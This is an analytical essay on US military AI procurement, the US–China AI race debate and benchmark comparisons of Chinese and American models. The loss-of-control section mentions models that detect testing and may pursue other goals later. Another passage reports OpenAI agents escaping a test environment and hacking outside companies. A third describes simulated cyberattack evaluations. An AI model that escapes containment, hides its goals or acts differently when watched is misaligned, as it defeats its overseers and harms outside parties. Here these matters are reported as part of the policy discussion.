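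OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are closer in practice than the public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests. In March 2026 OpenAI added contract terms against deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data, a practice nearly identical to Amodei's own example. The companies still disagree on principle. OpenAI objects to domestic monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained". If Congress authorised a large programme and attached some constraints, OpenAI would seem to have little basis for refusing, while Anthropic could still object. The weakness of Anthropic's position is that it depends on the good sense of whoever runs the company. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* makes special terms for governments conditional on "Anthropic's judgment", and another company could use the same freedom to block something that most voters want.

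### What staff objected to

The largest recent protest was the letter against Google's classified deal, which employees addressed to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 27 April 2026, while the company was still negotiating. The more than 600 signatories included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quoted them as writing that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) reported that they also felt responsible for preventing the technology's "most unethical and dangerous uses" because they worked so closely with it.

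After Google signed the Pentagon contract, Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on 28 April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract to employees the same day, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, said that managers had mainly encouraged staff to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. She found the terms "very broad" and worried most about AI agents because they can act so independently, The Next Web reported.

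By early May an open letter had about a thousand signatures, but protest had become harder to organise. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven dispute.

Liguori's complaint was about control, and people who believe that democracies should lead in AI can share it. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to take the customer's word for it. OpenAI's answer is partly technical. It keeps its models on cloud servers rather than installing them on weapons, runs its own safety software, and involves engineers with security clearances. That is a stronger answer than asking for trust, although OpenAI concedes that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive settings.

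In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI says it also held listening sessions with employees and brought in David Kris, an outside national security expert, while preparing its principles. It published them in July, more than four months after agreeing to the Pentagon deal.

### From "democracies should lead" to a particular contract

Even if the shared argument is right and democracies need to have the most powerful AI first, it does not follow that a particular company should supply it for a particular use.

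A country can lead in AI without any one of its companies, as long as others sell models of similar quality, but it is easy to slide from arguing for the country's lead to arguing for a company's. OpenAI, for example, lists a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" among its aims in a document on its work with foreign governments. If Amodei is right that rivals will quickly build whatever one company declines to build, a single refusal probably does little harm to national defence, but it also achieves less, since the work may go to someone else. OpenAI reached its classified agreement with the Pentagon one day after Amodei published his refusal.

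The companies can reply that if careful developers stay out, the Pentagon will buy from careless ones. OpenAI said that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. This is a better argument than national necessity, but it works only if a supplier keeps some influence after signing. The evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI won extra wording on surveillance within days. Anthropic was the first frontier company on classified networks, but the Pentagon still moved to exclude it when it refused to give up two limits.

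Dees accepts that the country needs military AI, but he wants the government to invest in open models that it and its allies can inspect and control, so that no company's policies can block their use. He does not say what these models would cost or how far they might lag behind the best commercial ones. Wei and Shu want the state to keep buying commercial models, but to make each one replaceable and to control the software that assigns tasks, records decisions and authorises action. They have not tested the design. If either approach worked, the armed forces could have good AI without depending on any one company's consent.

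How AI is used matters even more than who supplies it. The need to protect democracies fairly directly supports using AI to defend troops against drones or help Taiwan resist cyberattacks. Using Llama to repair aircraft faster is useful but hardly needs that justification. Mass surveillance of a country's own citizens contradicts the argument, which is why Amodei would allow every use in national defence "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

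American forces used Claude for targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. Iran is not competing to build frontier models, so the need to stay ahead of China does not settle whether a company should help choose targets there. To justify such work, the companies need the separate premise that elected governments decide which wars to fight and suppliers should not second-guess them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic accept that premise.

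That premise holds only if someone outside the armed forces can check what they do with AI. In August 2026 OpenAI warned that traditional oversight "becomes nearly impossible" when small teams must review systems working at machine speed, and it started an initiative to help public oversight bodies keep up.

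## The case that the race is dangerous and the case that it is overstated

Hegseth's case for speed and the companies' case for military work both rest on the assumption that the United States is in a race it cannot leave. Many AI safety researchers agree that a race is under way or about to start, but criticise the assumption because they think racing could itself end in disaster. Other critics think "race" is a poor description of what the United States and China are doing.

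People often argue both that the race is dangerous and that it is overstated, but the two objections can conflict. If China isn't racing, the United States could slow down without losing much, and Washington can largely avoid creating the danger. If China is racing as hard as it can, the danger is much greater, and the United States would lose much more by slowing down alone. Some sceptics also distrust the safety researchers. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises both AI companies and "AI safety" organisations for promoting risk tolerances "skewed by a purported AI arms race" and by speculation about existential risks.

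### Three ways a race could end badly

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) carries three risks: the United States could lose it, the rivals could go to war, and humans could lose control of AI. AGI would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which would far exceed them, might follow very quickly, because each generation of AI could help build a better one.

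They discuss losing only briefly, arguing that at most one country can win and that it might not be the United States. This is a weak reason not to race, since a country that stays out can lose too. It becomes stronger if, as they believe, China is not yet racing to superintelligence, because the United States might push China into a race by declaring one, and then lose.

The AI race could lead to war in several ways. As weapons become more automated, leaders have less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear state that is falling behind might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI also makes it harder to judge which country is stronger. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that countries can count each other's aircraft but can't easily compare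 the software that controls a drone swarm. Two countries might each expect to win a war, and learn which of them is stronger only by fighting.

The most alarming possibility is preventive war, in which a government attacks because it fears that a rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines or stop all its missiles. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But they also argue that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a race would make war more likely in any crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

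Other scholars are less worried. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND, James Fearon argues that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make the world more stable. If the most dangerous period is the one in which nobody knows how strong anyone else's AI is, getting through it quickly could be safer.

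Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the one new risk, and potentially a far worse one than the others. Training rewards an AI system for what it does, but developers largely cannot tell why it does it. A system that behaves well in training might pursue other goals later, and frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. A superintelligent system might harm people without hating them, simply by using resources they need.

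They argue that racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time to solve the problem and draws money and people away from safety research. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Worst of all, the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Schmidt chaired the 2021 commission that urged the United States to compete harder, so some supporters of competition share this fear.

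### Does racing make AI less safe?

The argument could hold without preventive war, but not without the claim that racing leads to losing control, and that claim needs more support than it gets. Rendall and colleagues write that it is "faster and easier" to develop AGI without regard for safety, citing one unpublished paper from 2022. This is surely true to some extent, because safety tests take time, but the argument depends on how much speed or performance a developer gains by skipping them.

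Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, asked a similar question about smaller wars, whether wartime pressure would lead armies to use AI systems that humans cannot reliably control. They called this "plausible but highly conditional". It depends on how much capability is lost by making the systems safe, and on whether armies want that capability more than they want reliable equipment. They thought the mechanism too speculative for even rough estimates. The same conditions apply to a race between the United States and China, although those two countries already have frontier models, which many smaller combatants would first have to obtain.

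The best reason to doubt that racing must make AI less safe is probably that competition could encourage some safety work. A general has good reasons to want AI that follows orders, so this could happen if the work that makes models safe also makes them more obedient and dependable.

But wanting reliable equipment does not always lead armies to test it properly. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000, that problem caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

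The Osprey is good evidence that the Pentagon can cut testing under time pressure, even when its own people will fly the aircraft. It is weaker evidence about rivalry, because the pressure came from a budget deadline and not from China or Russia. Similarly, only part of AI companies' haste comes from the contest between states, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still compete for customers if the United States and China stopped being rivals.

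The value of slowing down also depends on how hard the control problem is. If it is easy, developers will solve it even in a race. If it would take fifty years, a slowdown of two or three years would mostly postpone the danger. A slowdown helps most if the problem is hard but a few more years of work would solve it. Nobody knows whether that is the case. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

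The step from racing to losing control is plausible but far from established. Formal models of races give some idea of when it should hold. Rendall and colleagues think the possible loss is so large that even someone who thinks it unlikely would be foolish to ignore it.

### "Pacing the Frontier", and the reply "What about China?"

Some of the people building frontier models share these fears. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and by early August it had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

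The letter's signatories wanted to be able to slow AI development later, if it becomes too fast to understand or control. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and asked Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would make this possible. Newspapers have described the letter as a call to slow down, which is more than the signatories asked for.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a letter whose signatories were mainly concerned about AI that automates AI research. It also includes comments from signatories, some of whom went well beyond the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone,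 complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, that almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The share was much larger among the best-known people.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the signatories who run these companies, "They could just stop." They answer that the pressure is too great for any company or country to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. This explains why a company might want the government to impose a limit that the company won't adopt alone. The pressure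 doesn't prevent every pause, though. Altman said that OpenAI had to pause some training that July, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies.

The most common reply inside the Trump administration was "What about China?" Officials believed the United States had a lead of roughly six months in model ability and feared losing it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, which reprinted a New York Times report of August 2026. The economist Christian Catalini similarly asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves.

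This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the United States to stop by itself, but the signatories had already conceded that point. They asked for tools that would let rivals slow down together. One of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thought an arrangement could begin with just the United States and China. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts suggest a deal with verification, like those on nuclear weapons. It is therefore reasonable to ask about China, but the question is whether Beijing would join an agreement and keep to it.

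In September the debate moved from tools to slowing AI development. Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces". He accepted that some rules might be necessary but said he wanted to keep the American lead, because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help address the risks, though he offered no specific rules.

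Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much better version of that argument in June 2024. He thought the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead when safety required it, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Amodei's hope that chip controls would give democracies time to build AI more carefully rests on similar reasoning.

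Under this plan, a six-month lead allows at most six months of extra safety work, and less if the leader wants to remain ahead afterwards. The plan also works only if the government uses the lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They add that China would have to do nothing while the United States pulled ahead, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could tempt an American dictator as well as a foreign one. Aschenbrenner's argument is the best reply Washington has, but it supports a rather different policy from that of Hegseth, who told his department that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

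### Whether AI meets the definition of an arms race

Scharre thinks that military competition over AI is dangerous but is not an arms race. He uses a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979, in which the military spending of two or more states grows abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing, rather than for domestic reasons. The states must also be roughly equal in strength, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other.

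Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 to 25 per cent. The classic arms races are the naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear contest between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and linked policies, but Scharre thinks they do not meet the one about spending. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget of more than $700 billion. In the 2025 interview he still put the share at roughly 1 per cent.

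He also argues that AI is software that armies add to many other things, from payroll systems to drones, rather than a weapon that a rival can count, like a battleship or a missile. Wallace's definition doesn't strictly require a countable weapon, but without one it is hard to measure how much a country is spending or how much it has gained.

Scharre's spending figures leave a gap in the argument because they show that AI is a small part of the budget, while Wallace's test measures how fast the whole budget grows. If AI takes 1 per cent of military spending, doubling it in a year adds only one percentage point to total growth. The Pentagon could double its AI spending several years in a row before Wallace's test showed anything unusual. The test may be too coarse for a technology that is cheap compared with ships and that private investors mostly fund.

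More recent budget plans also make the answer less clear. The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group, equal to roughly 7 per cent of its entire 2020 budget. If Congress funded the request, this one programme could push spending growth beyond Wallace's normal range. But much of the money would buy drones rather than AI, and China's spending would also have to surge. Scharre's conclusion still looks right for AI in general, but it is less certain for autonomous weapons.

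### A technology more like electricity

Scharre sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, with uses across the whole economy, rather than as a weapon. He expects the most important long-term advantages to come from civilian uses, such as raising productivity and improving healthcare.

This is not reassuring, because Scharre's own history shows that a country that adopts a general-purpose technology late can suffer far more than one that loses a contest over a single weapon. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing output, and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent and China 6 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land.

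US officials have a good reply to the sceptics. They can accept that "arms race" is the wrong term and still say that falling behind would be a catastrophe. They can also point to Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI.

However, a contest like the industrial revolution calls for different policies from a sprint. Europe gained its lead over generations by changing how whole societies worked, and a lead of a few months would have mattered very little. If AI is similar, schools, factories and electricity supply deserve at least as much attention as how quickly the Pentagon installs each new model.

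Scharre's position partly overlaps with the safety researchers' view. He calls the competition a security dilemma that is partly about speed. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its rivals' fully automated weapons made bad decisions but made them faster. Stock exchanges faced a milder version of this problem when automated trading caused sudden crashes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can order two armies to stop in the same way.

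He therefore wants governments to test AI more thoroughly and to avoid talk of an "AI arms race", because such talk may encourage rivals to take shortcuts. But Scharre (2026) wrote in March that the Pentagon did need to adopt AI faster and that its new strategy was right to stress speed. He blamed the delays on slow bureaucracies and buying rules, and called it a fallacy to blame policies or ethical concerns.

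### Who gains from talk of a race

Other sceptics are more suspicious and ask who benefits from talk of a race. Rendall and colleagues quote AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare this to earlier cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats when they had inside information and something to gain.

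Companies can gain in at least two ways, through looser rules and government business. US House Speaker Mike Johnson offered both when he addressed a meeting of lawmakers and business leaders in March 2026. Fox News reported that he promised victory in the AI race if government resisted "the siren song of control" and industry became a "patriotic partner".

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* adds the democratic objection that invoking a race lets companies and safety organisations decide how much danger from AI the public should bear. They can do this because governments have not yet agreed on accepted levels of risk for AI, whereas societies settled on them for nuclear power and weapons during the Cold War.

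Government agencies have interests too. Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung wrote in Inkstick that the Pentagon uses AI partly as a "PR instrument" to win more tax money. The suspicion is reasonable because a foreign threat can help justify a budget request, but it needs evidence about particular decisions.

None of this shows that the threat is false, since a company can profit from a true warning. Companies in the industry also have different interests. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, makes money when Washington lets it sell them to China. Some of the executives with most to gain from a race signed the letter on pacing it, and critics promptly accused them of trying to keep out smaller competitors. If self-interest can explain both a call to hurry and a call to slow down, we can't use it to decide which is right.

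The better argument that the race is overstated is that Rendall and colleagues see little sign, in China's public statements or conduct, of a race to superintelligence. China's government plainly wants to lead in AI by 2030, which weakens any claim that American lobbyists invented the contest, but that is a different goal. Rendall and colleagues also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which is odd for a country that believes it is in a race for survival.

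### Dependence on a few firms

Haste may also leave the armed forces dependent on a handful of suppliers. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, see this as the latest stage of a long decline in the government's abilities. During the Second World War, officials set prices and decided which manufacturers got scarce materials. From the end of the 1970s, the government increasingly left technology to private companies and lost much of its capacity to build and maintain weapons, or even to manage their purchase. After the Cold War, mergers left a few dominant contractors but did not cut costs as planned.

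The Pentagon often rents the AI it uses. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. Toh and Mullins argue that renting limits the Pentagon's ability to oversee the models and data behind decisions about whom to attack. Renting can also make a supplier very hard to replace.

The Pentagon found it hard to drop Anthropic. In July 2026 the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but within a month it told them they could wait. Meanwhile the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, went on testing Anthropic's Mythos model for finding weaknesses in computer networks. A senior official who had recently left told The New York Times that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

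Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, agrees that relying on one AI supplier was a mistake, and his department is responding by using several. Officials told The New York Times that nearly all the military systems that used Claude had switched to other models, and that the Pentagon had installed a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. If so, no single company can force concessions from the armed forces by threatening to withdraw its AI. In October, Toh and Mullins were not convinced that the replacements were adequate.

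Even with good replacements, the Pentagon would still depend on a small group of companies for AI it rents. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with control of the data that military AI uses. They admit this would cost more at first and be less efficient. Officials who think they have months to win a race find that difficult to accept. If the sceptics are right and the contest will last for decades, the Pentagon has time to learn to do more of the work itself.

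### Questions of fact behind the four views

Officials who want speed, companies that supply the military, researchers who fear a race and sceptics who doubt that there is one disagree partly about values, such as how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead of China. But they also give different answers to questions that evidence could help settle:

- How far behind are China and Russia in model ability, chips and military adoption, and is China trying to reach superintelligence first?
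- Do companies take military work because of the rivalry, or because of money and pressure from the government?
- Once a company has supplied a model, can it, or anyone else outside the Pentagon, limit what the military does with it?
- Does racing make developers and armies neglect safety, and by how much more than ordinary commercial competition would?
- Do export controls and similar measures lengthen the American lead, or do they mainly push China to build its own chips?
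- Could the United States and China check whether the other was keeping to a limit on AI, and would either accept the inspections?

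## How close China and Russia are

China's best models are probably four to eight months behind the best American ones, while its best AI chips are about four years behind. Nobody outside China can say with much confidence how widely its armed forces use AI. Russia competes in neither frontier models nor advanced chips, but it has put simpler AI into its weapons and used them in a major war.

### Why the measures of China's models disagree

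Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, gives the smallest estimate of the American lead over China. It put the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026, and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464.

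The percentage doesn't mean much, because Arena scores work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing how good the models are. A more useful measure is how often voters would prefer the American model, which is about 56 times in 100 for a 39-point lead under the usual chess formula.

That advantage is small, and it only shows which answers people prefer. It is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a long project or break into a computer network. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly result from tuning models for the site.

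In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from one of China's leading developers, and found that it was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). The centre used nine benchmarks (sets of test tasks) covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

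To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fitted all the results, on a scale where a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It then checked when American companies had released a model as able as DeepSeek's. The closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

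On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 look only about two months behind. CAISI's scores on individual tests help explain why:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
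|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Both models score so close to full marks on the mathematics and science tests that those tests barely distinguish them. The large gaps are on the last three tests, none of which DeepSeek featured in its own report. Two of those three use tasks that are not public, so developers have had less chance to train on them or on similar tasks.

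CAISI is a US government office and so not a neutral judge of Chinese models, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar answer. Its index, which combines many benchmarks, shows Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The agreement supports CAISI's estimate, though the two indexes are built in similar ways and could share the same mistakes.

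### Whether Kimi K3 closed the gap

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which led some people to conclude that China had caught up with the US. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Shortly after its release, the model ranked third globally for "model intelligence", according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

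The gap had been narrowing before Kimi appeared. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models were 6 per cent behind US models in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

The independent blogger scaling01 (2026) examined the evidence in more detail in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Of the 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot published results, Kimi beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. The selection was weighted heavily towards images and agent work, and included no cybersecurity tests or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Moonshot had left out, Kimi scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

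The estimated gap depends heavily on the index used. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi was about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agents and short coding problems. On Epoch AI's broader index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The Epoch figure is probably the better guide to general ability, though it is not an official score because scaling01 combined early results to produce it.

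These backward-looking figures all measure how long ago an American model was as good as today's best Chinese one. Officials who want to know how long a lead will last need to ask when China will match today's best American model. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, scaling01's trend lines put that date at March 2027. That is 11 months after the announcement, roughly twice the backward-looking gap. It is only an extrapolation, and a single good Chinese model could overturn it.

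Comparing released models probably understated the American lead when Kimi came out, because Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models in development. Chinese companies may also have had models they hadn't released.

In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi was six months behind, and at least four, but added that "the months are denser now". When progress speeds up, a rival can be fewer months behind but no closer in ability. According to figures from Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The difference in ability is about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released some eight months apart.

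Hacking is a better test of military usefulness than website design, and Kimi did much worse at it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American government institutes, in which models attempted a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi got to step 17, while the best American models got to between steps 28 and 29. In another test, with 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

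Kimi completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so it could attack a small and badly defended business by itself. The two institutes tested it on only a few tasks and called the results preliminary. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a fuller study of two earlier Chinese models, found a lag of four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

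Recent estimates still differ. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Both could be right, since the first figure is a percentage of a score and the second is a possible delay. The Trump administration believes the US leads by roughly six months, which is consistent with the better evidence. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

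### A gap of years in chips

China is much further behind in chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. It found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. According to Huawei's plans, its next chip, due in 2026, would be less powerful than its best existing one.

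David Feith wrote for the Hudson Institute that Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip, then on sale for three months, was still not as good as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

CFR and Feith both credit export controls with holding Huawei back, and CFR argues for keeping them, so both have an interest in showing that the controls work. Product plans can also change. And China could connect five weaker chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip, if it can make enough of them and supply the electricity. But CFR took production into account and still concluded that Huawei was falling further behind.

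China is four years behind the United States in chips but only months behind in models, partly because Chinese developers don't depend entirely on Chinese chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, describes "a large and growing deficit in computing power" that they try to close by smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely. They also learn from American models through distillation, and reproducing an advance is usually easier than making it first.

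Chinese labs can also do a lot with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, its November 2025 model, with about 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is almost 16 times as high. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, not far below GPT-5's 150.

The shortage of chips may hurt China more when it runs models than when it trains them. A developer trains a model once, but every copy in use needs computing power for as long as it runs. As scaling01 points out, in a war it would matter how many copies each side could run and how fast. If two armies had equally good models for searching satellite images, but one could run five times as many copies, that army could search five times the area in the same time. Comparing only the quality of the models would not show this advantage.

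### What outsiders know about China's military

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no captured weapons or recent combat records to study. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) admits that the way China's military adopts AI is "opaque to Western observers", and so has to infer it from exercises, official documents and military writing.

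China's exercises show some ability. In March 2026 a group of uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted vessels together off Zhuhai, using AI that spread decisions across the group. But armies choose what to show in an exercise, so outsiders can't tell from one how many such boats China has, or whether they would keep working while an enemy jammed their signals.

Ruzic also draws on two articles by Wang Ronghui in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces. Wang proposed "dissipative warfare", which is meant to make an enemy's military, political and economic systems increasingly disordered through a fast cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Ruzic thinks this would exploit the time that Western forces spend on human review and certification. Hegseth's argument for removing delays would be stronger if China fought this way.

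This is weak evidence of a national strategy, because commanders may never adopt an idea proposed in a military newspaper. Ruzic also overstates China's strengths, crediting it with "unlimited defense budgets" and access to the most advanced chipmaking. Huawei's difficulties cast doubt on the second claim.

Public tenders can provide concrete evidence that a Chinese military unit wanted to buy a particular AI model and what it hoped to do with it, but not whether the software arrived, whether soldiers trust it, or whether it has changed how they would fight. A unit might ask for a well-known model because the name helps to win funding. Public tenders probably also leave out the most sensitive programmes, so counting them could overstate or understate the military's use of AI.

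Hegseth's claim that the US leads in military adoption of AI is unmeasured and no better supported. If American forces need 12 months to field a model, as in the earlier example, and Chinese models are eight months behind, China's forces would have to field an equally good model in less than four months to have it in use first. There is no reliable public figure for how long they take.

### Whether Beijing is running the same race

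The United States and China seem to have different priorities in AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, says the leading American laboratories have focused on expensive frontier models that need huge amounts of compute, while China has organised its effort around open development and rapid use of AI throughout the economy. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, a Chinese government programme called "AI Plus" promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare, education, science and public services. Brookings adds that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI too.

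A country with this aim needs a model that is good enough and cheap enough to use everywhere, even if it isn't the best in the world. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In the British institute's comparison, a full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

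It is harder to say whether Beijing prefers wide adoption or has settled for it. USCC notes that export controls have constrained China to some extent, and Brookings says that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of both chips and money. A government that wanted to reach superintelligence first but couldn't get enough chips might also promote cheap models and practical uses in the meantime, so its behaviour would look much the same.

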